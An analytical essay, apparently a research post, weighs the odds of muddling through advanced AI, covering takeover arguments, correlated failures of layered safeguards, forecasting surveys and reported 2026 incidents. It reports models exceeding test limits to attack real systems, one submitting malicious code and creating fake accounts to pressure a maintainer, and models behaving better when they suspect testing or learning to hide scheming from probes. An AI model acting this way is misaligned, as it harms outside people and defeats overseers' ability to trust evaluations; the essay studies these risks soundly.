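Yudkowsky denies that this argument depends on speed, though people often hear it as a claim that superintelligence will appear overnight. Germany invaded France in 1940 one battalion at a time, and France still couldn't rebuild its fortifications between the first and the second.

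This seems right about what developers can't test, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to fail. Another participant in the discussion noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new environment is dangerous only if it differs in a way that matters. The best answer is that this environment does, because a system that could take over would have an incentive to try that weaker systems mostly lack. But the incentive matters only if the system has goals that a takeover would serve, and whether developers can prevent such goals is the original question. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one.

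### Whether weaker systems teach enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of the hopeful reply in his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*. He put the chance above 10% that humanity would avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the problem badly, with little growth in safety research and no surprising breakthroughs.

Karnofsky thinks it is plausible, though far from certain, that AI of roughly human ability will be easy to align. Such a system would have learned ordinary human concepts from text, including what a supervisor wants, and might need only a little more training to act on them. Developers could also use imperfect checks, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous while people examine a random sample of the arguments. If this worked, safe systems would soon greatly outnumber dangerous ones and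 could do much of the research on controlling their successors.

That research wouldn't have to keep pace with capabilities indefinitely. One convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to act, or one method might work at every level of capability. Karnofsky compares imperfect safeguards to a bed net with gaping holes, which may still prevent malaria. He expects society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, but he thinks most successful human ventures do too.

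The three main objections he considers are that AI could become very powerful before developers have safe human-level systems to help them, that even human-level systems might be hard to build without dangerous goals, and that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He gives each less than a 50% chance of being right. But if each has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 78%. He claims only that luck could be enough, which is compatible with this figure but doesn't make success likely.

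One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has also weakened. The models he was writing about had received very little reinforcement learning, and he worried about future training that rewarded results after long stretches of unsupervised work. In the incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic finds that reward hacking in this kind of training gets harder to reduce as models advance.

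Barak makes the more recent case in the discussion of his review. He expects a long sequence of models to take on gradually more important work, long before anyone gives one absolute power. To take everyone by surprise, every model in that sequence would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He doesn't think developers will succeed by default, but if they fail, he expects them to have had "many shots and missed them all", with the harm from AI growing over time.

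Barak's critics worry that warnings could disappear while their causes remain. Companies train models not to repeat observed failures. This may remove the cause or only teach the model to avoid getting caught, and observed failures fall either way. A co-author of Barak's research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, disagreed with him on this point. The co-author expected observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero and look like progress.

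One commenter showed how gradual progress could still produce a sudden failure. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate reaches 23%. Nothing appears wrong for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the company survives the attempt, it has learned something, but it still needs a fix that will work from day 23 on.

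Barak objected that this treats AI as a single agent interested only in taking over. With many copies from several companies, some would probably misjudge their chances and get caught. Alexander's June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten adds that most AI systems should expect their developers to replace them before a takeover is possible, so even a rational system that wanted to cause trouble might gamble on an early attempt. These are good reasons to expect warnings from selfish or erratic systems, but they are much weaker if misaligned systems care about their successors' goals and are willing to wait.

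Daniel Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if he expected AI systems to repeatedly seize a company's data centre, get caught and be shut down before one could take over the world. Developers would then have several chances to study something close to the final danger. He doesn't expect such incidents, because he thinks progress will be continuous but too fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) allows for even less gradual change, listing among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

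### Layers that fail together

Developers usually respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding others. They train an AI to behave safely, test it before release, restrict what it can access and monitor what it does. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but the gaps in several layers rarely line up.

Suppose four layers of safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous failures. If the layers are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, of those failures get past all four. But if a common cause defeats every layer at once in 5% of cases, and the layers are independent in the other 95%, about 5% get through, more than 30 times as many.

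| Layers | How often a common cause defeats them all | Failures that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four, each missing 20% | Never | 0.16% |
| Four, each missing 20% | 5% of the time | 5.2% |
| Five, each missing 20% | 5% of the time | 5.0% |
| Four, each missing 10% | 5% of the time | 5.0% |
| Four, each missing 20% | 1% of the time | 1.2% |

Once the layers share a common cause of failure, adding another layer or making each one twice as good hardly helps, but making the common cause rarer helps a great deal. The gap between independent layers and layers with a common cause also grows with repetition. Over 20 dangerous failures, the chance that at least one gets through is about 3% with independent layers and 65% with the 5% common cause.

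A single cause can disable several backups at once in aviation too. An airliner with four engines is very unlikely to lose all of them to separate faults, but in 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four within minutes. The crew restarted engines after gliding out of the cloud and landed safely in Jakarta.

The equivalent for AI would be a system that can detect what its overseers are looking for. If a model can recognise a test, then pre-release tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of whether training worked may all fail, since they depend on how the model acts when observed. A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may also miss the same problems that the system misses. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can similarly become correlated across society if essential institutions come to depend on shared models.

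Testing each layer separately can easily miss a common cause of failure. In the example with the 5% common cause, each layer misses 24% of failures instead of 20%, a difference that could be mistaken for noise. Testing all four layers together is much more informative, because about five failures would get through in 100 trials, whereas with independent layers there would probably be none. But the trials have to include the common cause, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't safely include the most important one, a real opportunity for the AI to take over.

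Both sides agree that every safeguard can fail, but they disagree about whether safeguards will tend to fail together. Karnofsky and Barak expect different methods to fail for different reasons, so they think enough of them combined will catch most problems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly all of them to fail for the same reason, which is that the AI will be more capable than its overseers.

The scenario Alexander considers most likely is a narrow win. In the early 2030s, companies have AIs that do alignment research as well as the best humans on average, though they are much better at some things and worse at others. Some of these AIs behave strangely, and people argue about whether they are scheming or just buggy. Researchers never completely understand how models work, but they build good probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Companies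 then train models against the probes, which sometimes makes the models honest and sometimes teaches them to hide their scheming where the probes can't find it. The probes eventually overcome this problem, with help from many other methods.

Alignment efforts in Alexander's scenario succeed partly because all good things are, in his words, "correlated in a very lucky way". The same correlation makes it dangerous to rely on layered safeguards, because methods that tend to succeed together also tend to fail together. He acknowledges an obvious variant in which the models get better at hiding and become more and more misaligned. He is still hopeful because he can think of many ways to succeed, and misalignment would have to persist through all of them. That argument is strong only if those ways are independent, and several of them depend on the same probes in his scenario.

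Alexander gives even odds to a warning shot, by which he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID in March 2020. He thinks companies and journalists could dismiss smaller failures as ordinary bugs. On his estimate, there is about an even chance that partial fixes will have to work without the kind of shock that would force governments to support them.

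### The record of 2026

Nothing in 2026 came near that bar, but developers had many smaller failures to learn from. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The testers had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

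The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July, although it had turned on internet access deliberately. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in ways that affected real people or organisations. Across various models, AISI counted 19 such instances in 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). As far as AISI knows, nobody came to harm.

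People survived all these failures and eventually noticed them. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after a disclosure by OpenAI, and urged other developers to do the same, much as airlines learn from one another's accidents. But Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that the company didn't find until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

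Understanding the failures was harder. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company found no single cause in training.

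Anthropic's four incidents also support part of the hopeful case. The models stayed within their assigned tasks, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't try to hide what they had done. This behavior is closer to Barak's bounded misalignment than to a long-term plot. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its publicly available model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so the protections for ordinary users could have worked where the test environment failed.

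But several layers had weaknesses at once. The same outside company had built all four test environments. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's faulty reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The same reasoning had allowed the attack, and a common cause like this makes layers fail together.

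A layer can also fail because nobody has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a filter against help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report that also raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

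### Did the newer models improve?

In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. UK AISI ran its own replications, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

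The encouraging explanation is that training worked. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, and more capable models would get better at recognising tests anyway. The worrying explanation is that the newer models behave better because they think they are being tested. Suppose a model would attack 80% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it comes to suspect a test in nine runs out of ten, the measured attack rate falls from 80% to 8%, although its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

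The result is especially hard to interpret because suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 excused attacks on its targets by saying they were simulated. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. If thinking "this isn't real" makes a model more willing to attack, a model that thinks so more often and still attacks less has probably improved more than the figures show. But the improvement may be an illusion if the model mainly thinks it is being graded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change.

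A model's statements about its targets don't settle the matter either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the setting is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less trust, because a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

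The difficulty is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% in three earlier models. Anthropic didn't publish how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could find out by weakening the internal signals associated with being tested and checking whether the attack rate rises. Until they do, the 2026 results show that training can change how models behave in tests, but not whether the fix carries over to real work.

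### AI that repairs AI

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, fixes might keep up with more capable AI. Karnofsky and Alexander both rely on this possibility. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI research agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

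This is strong evidence that AI can produce partial fixes, but weaker evidence about the problems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. A researcher had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so agents could try many ideas and keep whatever improved the score. Nobody can reliably measure whether a model would behave well if it could take over. Fixes that work on small models may also fail on larger ones that can recognise when they are being tested.

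Choosing what to work on requires a different skill. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the 60% could easily be mostly or entirely luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The test is an imperfect measure of judgement because experts also disagree with one another, but the results show no sign that models' judgement is improving along with their coding and mathematics.

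Together, these results suggest that progress is uneven. AI can already speed up repairs to known, measurable failures, but finding the failures that nobody has measured still depends on a limited number of human experts, who also have to decide which of AI's many proposals deserve attention. The visible problems may therefore shrink quickly while others go unnoticed, which would make developers look safer than they are.

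A misaligned AI researcher might also do bad safety work on purpose. Alexander thinks this would be harder than it sounds. Such a system would try to align its successor with its own goals, so it would have to do real alignment research while giving its developers convincing fakes. He expects good monitoring to have a fair chance of catching this, and suggests offering AI systems deals to expose one another. But the developers would need enough expertise to recognise a fake, so the shortage of judgement is a problem here too.

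### Repairing the rules

Governments also learn from failures, but usually more slowly than companies. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

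| Proposal | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to outsiders, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

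These powers would address weaknesses seen in 2026. Evaluators inside a company could notice failures that the company had missed or preferred not to publish, and a regulator could keep an AI model out of use, as aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX. At present, a company decides for itself whether to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Approval before release would do less about systems that a company uses only internally, so the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the dangers that Christiano and Kokotajlo describe.

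The bill would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. If the length of task that leading models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as in Mozilla's data, models would by then complete tasks about ten times as long as when the bill passed. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before that date. Bills that Congress hasn't passed also lapse when its current term ends in early January, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

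Passing a law might not be enough either. The fictional scenario in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* includes plenty of regulation, but some rules never change, so people work around them, and lobbyists use AI to influence other rules. People could still shut down the automated factories they no longer understand, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. American rules would face a milder version of this problem while Chinese developers remained close behind.

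Congress might move much faster after a frightening incident, and having detailed proposals ready to pass would help. But lawmakers who wait for an incident are relying on it to come in time and to scare people without being too large to survive.

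## What probabilities have been given and what each side can defend

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, hosts the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In mid-2025, 230 forecasters gave Futurama a 27.1% chance of being the world that will have arrived by January 2050, AI-Dystopia 24.7%, Singularia 20%, Paperclipalypse 16.5% and AI-Fizzle 11.8%.

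Whether these numbers favour muddling through depends on which worlds count as muddling through. Futurama is the most likely single world, at 27%. Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds in which AI changes a great deal but civilisation recognisably continues, add up to 52%. Including AI-Fizzle, which also leaves civilisation recognisable, brings the total to 64%.

Someone could instead sort the worlds by how much people would like living in them. Futurama and Singularia together get 47%, AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse get 41%, and AI-Fizzle, in between, gets 12%. If the worlds are ordered this way from worst to best, the median falls in AI-Fizzle, even though the forecasters considered it the least likely of the five.

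The 64% also depends on the assumption that people could undo every version of AI-Dystopia. If permanent regimes account for more than about 55% of AI-Dystopia's probability, the middle's probability drops below 50%.

Later in 2025, after the number of Metaculus forecasters had grown to 245, the estimates were little changed at 30.6% for Futurama, 24.4% for AI-Dystopia and 19% for Singularia. But these figures predate the advances of 2026. By July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in November 2030 and a less demanding "weakly general" system in September 2027. An earlier Metaculus forecast had put the weakly general system in June 2028. If powerful AI arrives sooner, the world has more time to move out of the middle outcomes before 2050, so a new estimate might well be lower than 64%.

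Two small markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, use the same five worlds but set the date at 2150. Singularia is the modal outcome in Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, while Futurama leads in Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

| World | Metaculus, mid-2025 (for 2050) | First Manifold market (for 2150) | Second Manifold market (for 2150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
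| AI-Fizzle | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 17% | 7% | 30% |
| First three together | 64% | 55% | 51% |

The two markets' probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of four, but their totals for the middle outcomes are only four points apart. Neither market would be my first choice of evidence. Moderators will settle the first by their own opinion in 2150, and the creator of the second calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. In both, nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction.

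### How the list changes the answer

The way a question divides up the future can affect the forecasts themselves, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever options the question lists. They suspect that people start by giving every option an equal share, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but it appeared even among leading experts in decision analysis.

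A question's wording alone can suggest a partition. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" brings to mind two possibilities, yes and no, so someone who knows nothing about the weather may answer 50%. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" brings to mind seven days, and the same person may answer one in seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several of the classic experiments with 603 Americans. The effect mostly reappeared, but it was weaker than in the original studies and missing from some scenarios.

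This bias persists when people bet. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* describes experiments in which people traded on basketball and World Cup football results, and the bias showed up in their prices. Data from real markets on horse races and economic statistics were also consistent with it.

If the findings in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) apply to Manifold, its prices have the same problem as the Metaculus forecasts.

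An even split over the Five Worlds would give each of them 20% and the three middle ones 60% together, close to Metaculus's 64%. If, hypothetically, each answer were the average of a forecaster's real belief and an even split, a reported 64% would reflect a real belief of about 67%. If the question had listed only utopia, the middle and catastrophe, the same forecasters would have reported 50%. Small probabilities can change more in proportion, so someone who really gave extinction 2% would report 11% when choosing among five worlds.

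Any list of possible outcomes influences the probabilities people give, and even a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50%. A forecaster can divide the outcomes in several ways and check whether the answers agree.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), and members of the public. The institute has questioned the panel regularly since 2025.

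In 2025, the institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for the moderate scenario.

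Critics pointed out that these weren't probabilities. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 10% to call it rapid if it isn't. Both should answer 26%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The institute accepted the objection and changed the wording of its report.

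Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, and that panellists had no option for less progress. That complaint is much less convincing now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, four years before the end of the period.

In spring 2026, the institute asked a more useful question about how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade".

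| Importance of AI by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Anything less | Credit cards, for example | 30% | 34.5% |

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, and the experts give that answer more probability than any other, though far less than half. If all the futures in the top two rows, and no others, fell outside the middle, the middle would have a 65% chance in 2040. If only those in the top row did, the figure would be 89%. Neither assumption is safe, because agriculture transformed human life but left people in charge, and a technology no more important than electricity could still help a dictator stay in power forever.

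The panel's forecasts are rising. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. The superforecasters' forecasts changed most. In 2025, the largest group of them thought "technology of the decade" most likely, and nine months later the largest group chose "technology of the century". All these answers predate METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's advances in mathematics.

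### From capability to outcome

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying each by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

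In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their standard is higher than the panel's, yet they forecast that AI could meet it more than a decade sooner. Some of the gap comes from the panel's extra conditions about price and agreement, and some from the six eventful months between the forecasts, but most of it looks like real disagreement.

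Even so, the AI Futures Project's number is only the chance that a company will have such a system, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Whether people are still in charge afterwards also depends on whether the system obeys them, who controls it, how widely it is deployed and what governments do. Lifland and colleagues do expect trouble, partly because they think companies are not on track to align even an AI that can replace human AI researchers.

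Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middle outcome has a 95% chance of lasting until 2030 if no such system arrives before 2028. If one does arrive by then, a pessimist puts that chance at 30% and an optimist puts it at 70%. The project gives a 35–65% chance of arrival, which makes the overall chance of a middle outcome in 2030 53–72% for the pessimist and 79–86% for the optimist. So someone could accept the project's forecast in full and still think a middle outcome in 2030 more likely than not.

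Expert forecasts of catastrophe show the same separation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its panel's estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
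| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert puts the risk by 2050 at only about 5% even if the rapid scenario happens, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Christiano's figures imply a better than 30% chance of takeover within months of a carelessly built superintelligence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover wouldn't have to kill anyone and superintelligence is a stronger condition than the rapid scenario. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the dispute is about what happens after very capable AI exists, and that agreeing on timelines would settle less of it than people on both sides tend to assume.

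The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050 and 5% by 2100, without any condition on the pace of progress. When the institute asked four leading AI models in September, their median forecast was 6% by 2050, with individual forecasts from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute contrasts these figures with Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

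People are bad at estimating the probability of rare disasters, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier survey on human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

Subtracting the 2% from 100% doesn't give the probability of a middle outcome, because the remaining 98% includes benevolent superintelligence, a permanent dictatorship and a comfortable world in which people no longer decide anything. The panel took the possibility of a permanent dictatorship seriously. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

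Some of the panel's other answers help the case for muddling through. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and even odds that this would happen by 2035 if it happened at all. Such an event would be survivable, and governments could learn from it, though it might fall far short of what Alexander calls a warning shot. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

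### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions concerned AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
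| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. On any single question, the result was only two to four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, but they aren't, because all four resulted from the same general advance in language models.

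Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect forecasters to make this mistake, underestimating software and overestimating equipment that has to be built and paid for, but a couple of climate questions can't show much about AI.

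The olympiad result, which people who expect radical change often cite, gives only limited support to their view of the long-term risks. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

The *AI 2027* scenario made the opposite error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they raised to about 75% in July after more data came in. A year of progress in the scenario therefore took about 16 to 18 months in reality. The scenario had a leading model scoring 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. As far as the two errors can be compared, forecasting progress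 a third too fast is a smaller one than giving a 2.3% probability to something that happens.

Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. He adds that some experts don't think there is a general problem with AI forecasts.

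The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained human teams. According to Alexander, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Equalling them doesn't refute the prediction, but AI has come close to refuting it within two years.

Given these records, it would be reasonable to move most survey dates for AI capabilities earlier. The records give much less reason to change forecasts about whether people will stay in control, because no one has yet been proved right or wrong about that.

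### Multiplying the premises

Muddling through continues only if none of several dangers ends it, so its probability is found by multiplying the chance of avoiding each danger, given that the earlier ones were avoided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that runaway AI research doesn't end it by 2050. If so, there is an 80% chance that competition doesn't end it either, and then an 80% chance that the failure of partial fixes doesn't. The probability that muddling through lasts until 2050 is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%.

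If muddling through has a 38% chance and the other 62% splits evenly between utopia and catastrophe, each extreme gets 31%. Muddling through is then the most likely of the three outcomes, though still less likely than not. If either extreme has more than a 38% chance, that extreme becomes the most likely outcome instead. For muddling through to reach 50%, three equal chances would each have to be about 0.79, which is a lot of confidence to place in three separate arguments about a technology this new.

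The second and third numbers may be too low, however. They apply only to worlds that have already got past the first danger, mostly because research never accelerated out of control, and developers and governments in those worlds have more time to deal with the remaining dangers. If both numbers were 0.9, the result would be 49%.

The probability of an extreme outcome is also a product of several probabilities. To take over, AI might have to automate its own research, turn that into superintelligence, end up with goals that conflict with people's, and defeat every safeguard, rival and government in its way. Someone who gave these steps probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, which are again invented, would seem quite pessimistic, but their chance of takeover would be only 17%. Utopia requires the same first two steps, and then the superintelligence must be benevolent and the people who control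 it must allow everyone to benefit. If those last two steps each have a probability of 0.5, the chance of utopia is 12%.

Critics of the muddling-through view can answer that any one of several outcomes would be enough to rule it out. If gradual disempowerment had a 15% chance and permanent tyranny 10%, and both were independent of the 17% chance of takeover, the chance of at least one would be about 37%. Muddling through requires avoiding all of these outcomes, but each would happen only if several things went wrong together, so counting the conditions behind each prediction doesn't favour either side.

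Anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each multiply to about 35%. Multiplying a long chain of premises, from either side, gives too low a figure if later steps become much more likely once the earlier ones have happened and the estimates leave this out.

### How long the middle has to last

The longer muddling through has to last, the lower the yearly chance of it ending must be. For even odds of lasting ten years, that chance can be at most about 6.7%. The limit falls to about 2.7% for 25 years and 1.4% for fifty. Metaculus forecasters gave muddling through a 64% chance for 2050, which corresponds to a yearly chance of ending of about 1.8%.

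These limits apply to good departures from the middle as well as bad ones. Someone who predicts muddling through and thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but expects a benevolent superintelligence in the 2040s, isn't really forecasting a middle outcome for 2050.

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all should give the middle better long-term odds than the average yearly risk implies. Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%. The average is 5.25%, and a constant risk of that size would leave the middle only a 26% chance of lasting 25 years. But the chance is 88% if the true risk is 0.5% and 7% if it is 10%, which averages to about 48%.

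The risk could also be concentrated in a few years. A 20% chance of leaving the middle in each of the next three years, followed by no risk, gives about the same 25-year odds as 2.7% every year. The two views imply very different policies, because in the first case the outcome depends almost entirely on what happens before 2030.

### The ranges each side can defend

People who expect muddling through to last can defend a probability of roughly 50–80% that it lasts until 2050, and their critics can defend roughly 10–40%. The inputs in the table below are invented, but the evidence on research, competition and repairs doesn't rule them out. The last column gives the constant yearly risk of muddling through ending that would produce the same result over 24 years.

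| Position | Survives runaway research | Survives competition | Survives failed fixes | Middle outcome in 2050 | Yearly exit chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident defender | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 81% | 0.9% |
| Cautious defender | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% | 2.8% |
| Cautious critic | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 38% | 3.9% |
| Confident critic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11% | 8.9% |

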